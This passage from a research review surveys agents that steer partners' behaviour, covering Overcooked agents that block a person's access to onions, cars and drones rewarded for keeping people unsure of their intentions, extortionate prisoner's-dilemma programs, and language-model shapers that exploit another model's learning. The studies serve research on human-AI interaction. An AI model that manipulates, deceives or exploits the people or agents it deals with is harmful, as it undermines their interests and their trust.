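Suppose that in one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it on the counter beside their partner, but no reward follows. In another, a player finds a plate beside them, picks it up and delivers a soup worth 20 points ten steps later. With *γ* = 0.99, having a plate beside the partner is worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 18.1. Putting the plate there is one step earlier, so it is worth about 17.9. The agent learns to leave a plate for its partner even though no recording shows anyone doing so on purpose and succeeding.

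The agent may also overvalue actions it has little data on, and it can't try them out to correct the mistake. Hong and colleagues used an algorithm called conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that don't appear in the recordings.

However, the player in the recorded data who picked up the plate may have been going to get one anyway. If so, the plate didn't change what they did, and leaving one for a partner who wants an onion may be worth much less than 17.9. Only a test with people can show whether the inferred influence is real.

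#### The plate on the counter

For training, Hong and colleagues recorded 25 games of 1,200 steps each. Twenty used the ordinary rules. In the other five, one player also earned small rewards for moving ingredients onto counters, without their partner knowing. The researchers then recalculated the rewards in these recordings under new scoring rules. Soups counted double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered them, and in the other if they contained only tomatoes.

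Ten people played with the trained agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen. The offline agent scored higher than an agent that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated only the ten highest-scoring recordings, and one that had trained in a simulator with a population of artificial partners, both under the ordinary scoring and on the new tasks.

In one game where deliveries by the human counted double, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to collect ingredients. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying and used the plate to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues confirmed that this sequence didn't appear in the recordings, although its separate steps did.

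#### Blocking the onions

In their next experiment, Hong and colleagues added a latent strategy. Unlike LILI, their agent allows for changes in the partner's strategy during a game. An encoder turns the last four states into eight numbers that represent this strategy, and training discourages abrupt changes in these numbers. In the Overcooked version, the decoder predicts only which of six actions the partner will take next.

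Tomato soups again counted double. In the new recordings, one player knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to influence the other, and these recordings, unlike the earlier ones, included deliberate attempts to do so. The agent learned to block its partner when they headed for the onions, and to return to its own work once they turned towards the tomatoes.

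The same ten people played another 30 games for each kitchen and method. The agent with a latent strategy earned far more than agents trained with plain imitation or offline reinforcement learning. It also beat an offline version of LILI and an agent that received the recent history but had no separate training objective for representing the partner. Hong and colleagues suggest that learning is easier when the network learns to model the partner separately from learning how to influence them.

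To check whether a better score just reflected better cooking, the researchers paired every agent with a script that always went for the onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then scored about the same. The advantage with people must therefore have depended largely on how people responded, which demonstrates influence more directly than the higher rewards in the RILI studies.

It is less clear that people's strategies changed in a lasting way. Hong and colleagues point out that the agent and its human partner scored much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. But some of this rise would happen even if the agent had no influence, because players have to cook a soup before they can deliver one, and people get used to the kitchen. And someone who can't reach the onions might take a tomato only because it is available. Researchers could test this directly by having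 the agent stop blocking the onions and counting how often the person went back to them.

### Later systems

Much of the later work uses latent strategies to adapt to partners instead of steering them. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describe agents that sort partners' play into clusters and learn a good response to each. During a game, the first paper's agent tracks which cluster fits the current partner, using a method called fixed-share that keeps any cluster's weight from falling too low.

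Redistributing a small share of the weight equally among the clusters after each observation helps when the partner changes. Suppose there are two clusters, A and B, and each observation fits the correct one three times as well as the other. Starting from even odds, ordinary Bayesian updating puts the odds against B at 59,049 to 1 after ten observations of A. If the partner then switches to B, it takes ten observations of B to return to even odds. If the agent instead redistributes 2% of the total weight after each observation, B overtakes A after about four.

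*CooT* (2025) describes an agent that adapts by reading its record of recent games with a partner. When researchers swapped one artificial Overcooked partner for another with different preferences, the agent took 3.67 games on average, and at most six, to play as well as it would have without the swap.

Researchers are also studying influence in dialogue and among language models. Hong and colleagues proposed dialogue as a test of whether their findings hold beyond a simple game. *DiPS* (2026) uses offline reinforcement learning to learn which dialogue policy to use at each turn when trying to persuade people to evacuate in an emergency. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that language-model agents can steer how other such agents learn in repeated games.

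### What a latent strategy reveals about the person

A latent strategy contains only the information its training requires. In LILI, it has to predict the agent's next states and rewards. In Parekh and Losey's method it has to predict only the rewards, and in Hong and colleagues' method only the partner's next move. If two people hold different beliefs but act the same way, training doesn't require these methods to distinguish between them.

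Three players might all start fetching tomatoes for different reasons. One has worked out that tomato soups are worth more, one thinks the onions have run out, and one has given up trying to get past the agent. If their last four states look the same, the encoder gives all three the same *z*. Yet they would probably behave differently once the agent stepped aside, and only the first has learned anything true about the task. An agent rewarded for tomato soup has no incentive to distinguish between them until their behaviour diverges.

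The numbers in *z* also have no fixed meaning. If someone scrambled them reversibly and the decoder began by unscrambling them, every prediction would stay the same. So a designer can't assume that, say, the third number measures trust.

An agent that models its partner's beliefs still can't observe them. In the merging controller built by Mun and colleagues, the driver's belief about the car affects their driving only through their current strategy, so their driving is indirect evidence of that belief. The controller also uses the car's own recent behaviour as evidence. If the car has just merged assertively, the driver probably believes it won't yield. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the driver noticed the merge and drew the expected conclusion. Sagheb and colleagues treat latent-strategy methods as approximations to a fuller model that includes how the person's responses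 change over time.

An agent can still represent more about its partner than its designers asked for. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with a general-purpose memory but no component for modelling partners. The agents could decide whether their partner prepared ingredients or served soup, and the artificial partners differed in how fast they did each job. A simple linear classifier could identify a partner's speeds from the agent's memory, but it worked much less well for agents that had no control over what their partner did. An agent that can influence its partner therefore has more reason to represent what the partner is good at.

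*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) comes closer to detecting what a partner has learned. It reports that an agent's latent layer showed whether its artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and that the agent chose different actions depending on the stage. The researchers knew each partner's stage because they had trained the partners. To check whether an agent represents what a human partner has learned, they would need another way to measure the person's learning, such as asking them or testing them without the agent.

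## What happens when people learn to anticipate the influence?

People who repeatedly interact with the same agent learn about the agent as well as the task. If a car always merges left in front of a driver, the driver can prepare to pass on the right. Sadigh and colleagues' planner can't predict this adaptation. In 2022, Sagheb and colleagues tested how quickly the planner's influence wears off.

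### Thirty-six drives with the same car

The researchers gave a simulated car this kind of planner and rewarded it for slowing the human driver without crashing. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Each encountered the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each drive and chose whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

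The table compares the last meeting with the first. Negative values mean that, in the last meeting, online participants passed more often or in-person drivers got further along the road.

| Setting | Online, choosing to pass | In person, distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| All three | *Z* = −5.80, *p* < 0.001 | *t*(29) = −5.95, *p* < 0.001 |
| Highway | *Z* = −4.58, *p* < 0.001 | *t*(9) = −2.4, *p* < 0.05 |
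| Intersection | *Z* = −3.84, *p* < 0.001 | *t*(9) = −3.1, *p* < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | *Z* = −1.16, *p* = 0.25 | *t*(9) = −5.6, *p* < 0.001 |

The only exception is the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The car therefore had little influence to lose. Among in-person drivers, the roundabout produced the clearest change.

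The in-person drivers had practised on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so they weren't just learning to handle the simulator. But they may have been learning to drive around other cars in general, rather than to anticipate this car's influence. A comparison group that met a car not designed to slow them would have separated the two.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) had already shown how readily people exploit a car once they know what it will do. In an online game, two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the closer one has the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds for 13 cents each, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the car backed off the bridge whenever a person drove onto it. In this group, 16 of the 18 people took the bridge out of turn, and all 16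 did it again. The game shows people finding a fixed response and using it, but it doesn't show influence fading, because this car wasn't trying to influence anyone.

### A model in which the person's rule can change

In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues proposed a framework that lets the person's way of responding change too. It describes the person with two hidden variables. The first, *z*, is their current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, *φ*, is the rule by which they choose strategies, such as "slow down if the car merges, speed up otherwise". Writing *s* for the physical situation, *a*_R and *a*_H for the actions of robot and human, and a prime for the next value:

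*a*_H = π_H(*s*, *z*)

*z*′ = *g*_s(*s*, *a*_R, *a*_H, *z*, *φ*)

*φ*′ = *g*_l(*s*, *a*_R, *a*_H, *φ*)

Here *g*_s and *g*_l are the short-term and long-term dynamics. The robot observes *s* but has to infer *z* and *φ*, so the problem is a POMDP. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward across all meetings.

An invented example shows what the third equation adds. Suppose slowing a commuter is worth 1 on each of the first four days and 10 on the fifth, when there are roadworks. A merge always slows a commuter who still yields, but each merge has a 20% chance of making them switch permanently to overtaking afterwards. A planner that treats *φ* as fixed merges every day and predicts a total of 14. On average it gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 4.10, or about 7. A planner that predicts the change in *φ* merges only on the fifth day and gets 10.

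#### Getting the older methods back

Sagheb and colleagues call the framework "unified" because leaving parts of it out yields earlier methods. They get the game-theoretic planner by dropping *φ* and setting *z* equal to the car's planned actions, as though the driver could see the plan. The car already has its plan, so nothing is hidden from it and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. If the driver responds optimally to the plan, the result is the nested problem that Sadigh and colleagues solved.

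For latent-strategy methods such as LILI, designers keep *z* but hold *φ* constant (*φ*′ = *φ*). They also replace the robot's probabilities for the hidden variables with a single best guess, and assume that these variables will become known at the next step, so the robot has no reason to probe for them. Parekh and Losey's RILI estimates the partner's rule from recent rounds, so it can recover after the rule changes, but it doesn't predict that its own actions will change the rule.

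The framework did better than both kinds of method with simulated people. In one test, if the car had merged in front of the simulated driver in more than three of their last six meetings, the driver started committing first, like a driver in the merging game who accelerates early. After a crash, the driver went back to reacting. The planner's *φ* had the same two values, committing first and reacting, so its designers had given it the right list of rules to choose from. With real people, someone still has to write that list or find a way to learn it.

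### Rewarding the robot for being hard to read

Planning over every way that *z* and *φ* might develop takes a lot of computation. Sagheb and colleagues therefore also describe a one-step version, in which *z* is what the person wants and *φ* is what the person believes the robot wants. The robot assumes that everything hidden will be revealed two steps from now, which leaves only the next change in *φ* to plan for. It then maximises

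*λH*(*φ*′) + Σ *r*_R(*s*)

where *H* is entropy and *λ* sets how much the person's uncertainty is worth. With *λ* = 2 and entropy in bits, keeping a person 50% sure instead of 90% sure that a drone wants to avoid collisions is worth an extra 1.06, and the drone would sacrifice up to that much ordinary reward to do it. Sadigh and colleagues' probing car earned a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver. Here the bonus is for increasing the person's uncertainty about the robot.

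This bonus doesn't obviously follow from the general framework. The 2022 paper added the same formula directly to the game-theoretic planner. The formula works only if uncertain people tend to yield, which the three equations don't imply. With a different *g*_l, the best policy might be to make the robot's intentions as clear as possible.

In the 2022 paper, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the car's controls and rewarding it for varied trajectories. They ran all the versions against five kinds of simulated driver, two of which imitated the first four and last four highway drives of the in-person participants. The bonus for uncertainty about the car's goals slowed every kind of driver more than the standard planner or the noisy one did.

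#### The drone

Eleven people then walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone's reward rose with its forward speed and fell if it hit someone, so it gained when the person let it go first. If the person didn't, it had to reverse. Each participant had 25 meetings with a standard game-theoretic drone, which always gave way at the same distance, and 25 with the one-step drone, which switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close.

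The standard drone spent significantly more time reversing (*t*(327) = 13.02, *p* < 0.001). Participants also seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the drone, but the rise in its reversing time from the first eight meetings to the last eight wasn't significant (*p* = 0.09).

This is weaker evidence than the first test suggests. Time spent reversing measures what the drone did, and the two drones had different rules for when to reverse. A drone that sometimes holds its course until a person is very close may reverse less even if the person walks as before. The study also doesn't establish that influence faded with the standard drone, so it can't show that unpredictability prevented the fading.

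#### One hundred and eighty drives

The 2025 driving study tested the full framework, using a solver that samples possible futures instead of computing them all. Twenty people each drove 180 trials, 30 on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three cars. One car used the standard game-theoretic planner, another used the same planner with random noise added to its controls, and the third used the unified planner. All three had the same reward as the car in the 36-trial study, with no bonus for confusing people.

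Drivers made less progress with the unified car than with either of the others, in both settings (*p* < 0.001). At the intersection, the unified car also had fewer collisions than the other two. On the highway, it collided about as often as the noisy car (*p* = 0.87), perhaps because drivers there could keep weaving between lanes to get past. In example drives from the end of the intersection trials, the unified car was still crossing first, while drivers had found ways around the other two. However, the statistical tests compare averages over all the trials, so they don't measure how fast each car's influence declined.

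Afterwards, participants rated the unified car as harder to predict than the standard car (*p* < 0.05) and the noisy one (*p* < 0.001). Random jitter evidently did little to hide where a car was heading. For the unified car, participants also agreed more strongly than for either of the others that they had changed their inputs because of what the car was doing (*p* < 0.05 for both). That question measured whether people felt pressure to adjust, but not whether they minded it.

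### Influence that depends on being misread

In these studies, the robots that kept their influence were the ones people found hard to predict. The drone's designers had made unpredictability a goal. The unified car was rewarded only for holding drivers back safely, but its planning still produced a policy that drivers found hard to anticipate.

The reward helps explain why. Sagheb and colleagues describe the car's purpose as keeping drivers to a safe speed, but the formula contains no speed limit. It penalizes the driver for going faster at any speed, while the driver's own score rewards it. Apart from avoiding collisions, a goal they shared, whatever the driver gained the car lost. When a robot's goal is the opposite of a person's, anything the person learns about its plans is likely to help them get around it. The results shouldn't be extended to robots that share their users' goals. The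 studies also had few participants, all recruited around one university, and those in the drone and long driving studies were mostly young men. They were playing for points or building a tower, and might act differently in a real car.

Mun and colleagues tested in simulation whether a car needs to be unpredictable or only assertive, using a version of their merging controller that was assertive but easy to predict. Simulated drivers advanced 1,963 units against it, almost the same as against the car that predictably yielded (1,958) and much further than against the unpredictable one (1,534). Mun and colleagues conclude that predictability made the difference. But this result was nearly built in, because they had programmed the simulated drivers to turn cautious when uncertain and aggressive after several steps of being fairly sure, whatever they were sure of.

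Their 30 human participants never encountered the predictable, assertive car, so nobody knows whether real drivers would have let it in. They did encounter a compromise car that yielded predictably until it had succeeded in fewer than 60% of its last five merges, or until it inferred that the driver expected it to yield. Then it became unpredictable. This car held drivers back about as well as the always unpredictable car (*p* = 0.81). Its median trust rating was 3, compared with 2 for the always unpredictable car, but still below the rating for the predictable car.

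### When robot and person want the same thing

Much of robotics assumes that robots should be *transparent*, meaning that their actions should reveal what they intend and what they can do. A robot arm might exaggerate its path so that a co-worker can tell early which block it is reaching for. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) asked whether transparency is always best when the person and the robot share one reward. They concluded that it depends on how much time there is and how fast the person learns.

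In the simplest example, a person and a robot jointly move along a line from 0 to 2. Ending at 0 earns 1 point and ending at 2 earns 2 points. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. At each step, the person can move the pair by 0.2 in either direction and the robot can move it by 0.1. The robot is either "capable" or "confused", and a confused robot can move only left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

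If the person knew the robot was capable, they could both move right at every step and earn 2. If the person moved right at every step and the robot turned out to be confused, they would end at 1.1 and earn nothing. Always going right therefore earns 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, while going left always earns 1. The best policy for both kinds of robot is to go left, so the person never learns which kind they had. Sagheb and colleagues call such a robot *opaque*.

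This depends on the person learning slowly. In the example, watching the robot move right only gradually raises their belief that it is capable. Someone who could tell from a single move whether it was capable would do better to step right once and look. If the robot also moved right, they could carry on and earn 2, and if it moved left, they would still have time to go back and earn 1. The expected reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. In simulations with different numbers of steps and learning rates, opacity was optimal from fewer starting points, and transparency from more, as interactions grew longer or people learned faster.

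Two studies with people used short tasks in which the theory favours opacity. Thirty online participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time and earned more with opaque partners overall (*p* < 0.05). In person, 13 people took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks, scoring points when both chose the same kind of block. They judged whether the arm was capable or confused with 75% accuracy when it was transparent and 48% accuracy, no better than guessing, when it was opaque. They still scored more with the opaque arm (*p* < 0.001). People did not clearly prefer one kind of partner in either study.

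In the block-stacking study, the opaque arm was probably easier to predict than the transparent one, so the result is weaker support for keeping people in the dark than it may seem. The opaque arm picked the same blocks whatever its abilities, while the transparent arm varied its choices to show what it could do. People didn't know what the opaque arm could do, but they only needed to anticipate its next block, and they could. The drone, by contrast, kept people from predicting whether it would give way, which was exactly what someone crossing its path needed to know.

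*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports similar evidence from shared control of a robot. Showing people which goal the robot had inferred improved coordination, but showing them its full set of probabilities did not consistently improve it further.

### Influence that survives being understood

Opposed interests don't always make confusion useful. In the other half of the bridge experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave 37 people a car that cooperated until someone took the bridge out of turn, and then punished them in the next round. The punishment came from an altered Stackelberg problem, in which the car maximises its own reward while holding the driver's expected reward at or below a cap *θ*:

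max over *π*_R of *V*_R(*π*_R, *π*_H\*), subject to *V*_H(*π*_R, *π*_H\*) ≤ *θ*

Here *π*_R is the car's policy, *π*_H\* is the driver's best response to it, and *V*_R and *V*_H are their expected rewards. With no cap, the car's best plan was to take the bridge first every time. With a cap of 2 cents, it drove onto the bridge and blocked the way for 18 seconds before finishing. It also honked when someone bullied it and throughout the punishment.

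Of the 31 people in this group who took the bridge out of turn, 14 did so only once, compared with none of the 16 in the control group (*p* = 0.0016). One participant said they realised after a single punishment that the gain wasn't worth it. The study can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment, but Cooper and colleagues observed informally that without the horn people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did.

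This influence grew as people worked out the car's policy, because under that policy, bullying the car left them worse off. Drivers who knew the highway car's plan, by contrast, could see where to pass. So whether influence lasts depends partly on whether yielding is still the person's best choice once they know what the agent will do.

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, object that making a car unpredictable can amount to "strategic dishonesty", and try to influence people through a policy that everyone knows. Their car signals at an intersection by nudging forward, and it commits publicly beforehand to how often it will nudge when it plans to go and how often when it plans to stop.

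Suppose the car plans to go in 30% of encounters, and a driver is careful only if they think the chance that it will go is at least 50%. If the car nudges only when it plans to go, the driver is careful in 30% of encounters. If it also nudges in three-sevenths of the cases where it plans to stop, it goes after half of its nudges. Even a driver who knows exactly how the scheme works is then careful after every nudge, or in 60% of encounters.

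The driver also has to trust the signal. Peng and colleagues model trust as a weight between 0 and 1 on the evidence from the nudge, with the remaining weight on the driver's prior belief. Even a nudge that always meant "go" would then move this driver's belief only to 0.3 + 0.7 × trust. If trust is below about 0.29, no signalling scheme can make the driver careful.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, and assumed that each driver's level of trust is constant and available to the car. A real driver who hadn't read the published scheme would see only a car that nudges forward and then, half the time, stops, and might well learn to ignore the nudge.

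## Can an agent exploit the way its partner learns?

In most of the driving studies, people's learning weakened the car's influence. But an agent can also benefit when its partner learns, because the agent partly controls the experience its partner learns from. Economists studied this in repeated games long before roboticists built cars that took it into account when planning.

### Teaching before taking

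Suppose a lender can make up to eight loans to the same borrower. The borrower gains 1 by repaying a loan and 2 by keeping the money. The lender's estimate of the chance of repayment starts at 60%. It moves 30% of the way towards 100% after each repayment and 30% of the way towards 0% after each default, and the lender stops lending if the estimate drops below 50%. A borrower who keeps the first loan gets 2 in total, because the estimate falls to 42% and no more loans follow. A borrower who always repays gets 8. One who repays six times raises the estimate to 95%, so they can keep the seventh loan, still receive the eighth and keep that too, for a total of 10.

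*Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) models adaptive learners, who respond only to their own past experience, and sophisticated players, who forecast what everyone else will do. In *strategic teaching*, a farsighted sophisticated player compares plans for several rounds, taking into account how each would change the learners' behaviour, and picks the one with the highest discounted payoff.

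In repeated trust games and in contests where players try to guess a set fraction of the average guess, the model described and predicted behaviour better than a model with only adaptive learners. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) reports a further test on 25,000 observations from 28 sessions, in which a teaching model fitted modestly better than the competing model. This suggests that some people teach for gain, though a better fit is only indirect evidence of what the players intended.

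### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

An agent can sometimes exploit a learner without predicting anything during the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs, the agent's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more in any single round, whatever the other player does. In a long series of rounds, players can reward cooperation and punish defection, and researchers used to assume that no simple strategy could force an unequal split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. An agent that remembers only the last round can force the long-run average scores, *x* for itself and *y* for its partner, to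 satisfy

*αx* + *βy* + *γ* = 0

however the partner plays. They call these *zero-determinant strategies*, after a determinant that becomes zero in the proof. The agent can't choose just any *α*, *β* and *γ*, because its probabilities of cooperating have to stay between 0 and 1.

For example, an agent can demand that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 be three times its partner's gain:

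*x* − 1 = 3(*y* − 1)

To enforce this, it calculates how far each round departed from the target and adjusts its chance of cooperating in the next round by 1/26 of that amount.

| Last round (agent, partner) | Agent's gain − 3 × partner's gain | Chance that the agent cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
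| Defect, cooperate | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Defect, defect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0% |

The agent's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game the adjustments must average zero. Each adjustment is a fixed fraction of the value in the middle column, so those values must also average zero, which gives the equation above.

If the partner always defects, both players get a payoff of 1. If the partner always cooperates, the agent cooperates 64% of the time and gets 3.73, while the partner gets 1.91. The partner therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though the agent takes three quarters of the gains.

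Press and Dyson simulated a partner that raised its own score in small steps against an agent demanding five times its partner's gain. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully, which gave the agent 3.94 and the partner 1.59. They note that an agent facing such a learner can leave its strategy unchanged. An agent can also fix its partner's score anywhere between 1 and 3. By slowly varying that score to reward an arbitrary habit, it could train the partner to adopt that habit.

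A partner who realises that the agent might respond to resistance can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better split. Extortion also works badly between extortioners, who each get a payoff of 1. They could avoid this by recognising one another, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that the advantage would be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

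### Do people give in?

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs for 10 cents a point. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were *generous*, meaning they always cooperated after their partner cooperated, sometimes cooperated after their partner defected, and would not finish ahead of their partner on average. The instructions didn't say whether the opponent was a person or a computer.

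The extortionate programs outscored the students they played but earned less than the generous programs did. The strongly extortionate program, designed to gain three times as much as its partner, averaged 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 it would have earned with a fully cooperative partner. The strongly generous program averaged 23.7. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10% less reduced a student's earnings by about 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9.

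Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. Students may instead have needed more than 60 rounds to discover that cooperating earned them more, though Hilbe and colleagues doubt this because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) examined both explanations with 256 students and the two strong programs from the earlier study. They varied the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. The table shows which program earned more.

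| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students didn't know** | Generous | Generous |
| **Students knew** | No significant difference | Extortionate |

When students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer program, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Students facing the extortionate program cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have earned if both sides had always cooperated.

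The two studies agree where their conditions match. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person, and need time to figure out a strategy that involves chance. This is a problem for anyone who relies on retaliation to keep AI agents in check, because people often know that they are dealing with a machine and may deal with it many more than 60 times. Telling people that they were dealing with a machine made extortion more profitable, although such disclosure usually protects people.

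### Shaping another learner's updates

An extortionate program follows a fixed rule and waits for its partner to adapt. In *opponent shaping*, the agent goes further and chooses its actions to influence how another learner updates its policy.

The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let *a* be a number that sets the agent's policy and *b* a number that sets the partner's, and let *V*_A and *V*_B be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes *a* in the direction that raises *V*_A while treating *b* as fixed. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step of its own, *η* ∂*V*_B/∂*b*, and takes the derivative through that step:

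direction of change for *a* = ∂*V*_A/∂*a* + *η* (∂*V*_A/∂*b*)(∂²*V*_B/∂*a*∂*b*)

The second term multiplies what the agent gains from a change in *b* by how much *a* affects the partner's next change in *b*. Sadigh and colleagues' merging planner used a similar gradient, but with the driver's best reply instead of a learning step.

For example, suppose an agent contributes *a* to a shared job and its partner contributes *b*. The partner learns to match the agent, so *V*_B = −½(*b* − *a*)². The agent gains 2 for each unit the partner contributes and loses ½*a*² through its own effort, so *V*_A = 2*b* − ½*a*². An ordinary learner ignores its effect on the partner's learning, so it reduces *a* to 0 to avoid the effort. The partner follows, and the agent gets 0. LOLA instead changes *a* in the direction −*a* + 2*η*. If each learning step closes half of the gap between the players (*η* = 0.5),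 both end up contributing 1, and the agent gets 1.5.

The agent would get 2 by contributing 2. LOLA doesn't reach this because it considers only the partner's next learning step. Garcia Segura and colleagues list this among its weaknesses, along with the need to know the partner's learning rule and the difficulty of estimating second derivatives from noisy data. Even so, two LOLA agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma can learn tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move.

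*Model-free* shaping avoids these problems by treating a series of the partner's updates as one long game. The partner plays an episode, updates its policy, and plays again. The agent receives the total reward from all the episodes and learns by trial and error which early behaviour leads to a partner that is more rewarding to play with later. The agent needs no formula for the partner's learning. Xie and colleagues' LILI also maximised reward across rounds, but its partners switched strategies by fixed rules, whereas these partners are being trained.

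#### One language model shapes another

ShapeLLM, a method by Garcia Segura and colleagues, brings model-free shaping to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters. They played in sets of five episodes, each 20 rounds long. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five, so its training rewarded it for how its play affected the learner's updates. The shaper's prompt contained the last round and a running count of past outcomes.

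The table gives average rewards per round after training. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do very badly if neither swerves. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
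|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation. Shaping then led both players to cooperate, and the partner earned nearly three times as much as it would have with another ordinary learner. So the same method can exploit a partner or help it, depending on the game and the shaper's reward.

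In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the partner kept cooperating for 0.10 a round when it could have earned at least 1 by defecting. This is worse for the partner than Press and Dyson's extortion, under which it still earns more by cooperating. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and then reduced it slowly. By then the partner had probably almost stopped trying defection, so it had little chance to discover that defecting would earn it more.

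The results don't depend on an especially trusting partner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers with partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, the shapers averaged at least 3.95 in every case. However, each shaper faced the partner it had trained with. The models were also very small by current standards and could communicate only by choosing one of two moves.

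Researchers are also trying to use shaping for the common good. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to simulated companies and investors who could spend money on reducing climate risk. Their method works with *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turns out than the player's average. For two players, with *A* for the agent's advantage and *B* for its partner's, the agent learns from

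*A*ₜ + *βγ* (Σ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*ₖ) *B*ₜ, summed over earlier steps *k*,

where *γ* discounts over time and *β* sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has recently done well, actions that help the partner get extra credit. If it has done badly, they get less, which amounts to a form of reciprocity. In the simulation, agents trained this way produced the highest total wealth. However, Duque and colleagues had to make spending on climate 70 times as effective as in the original simulator before private and collective interests clearly conflicted.

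### Adversaries trained on models of people

A person can't play thousands of practice games while an agent learns to influence their choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead fitted a neural network to people's choices in a task and used it as a substitute. They used reinforcement learning to train an *adversary* to steer the network's choices, then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

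In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people prefer one of them, the target. The researchers fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

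The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards people saw. It first rewarded the target square several times in a row. Once the network predicted that the person would choose the target again, the adversary placed a reward on the other square, where the person was unlikely to find it. If the person did try the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. With people who tended to alternate, it waited to place a reward on the other square until they had just tried it and were about to switch back.

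These tactics depended on an accurate model of how people choose. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning rule. It biased 73% of the Q-learning model's choices towards the target, but only 58% of the choices of the network fitted to people. So an adversary that assumed people follow Q-learning would have lost most of its advantage.

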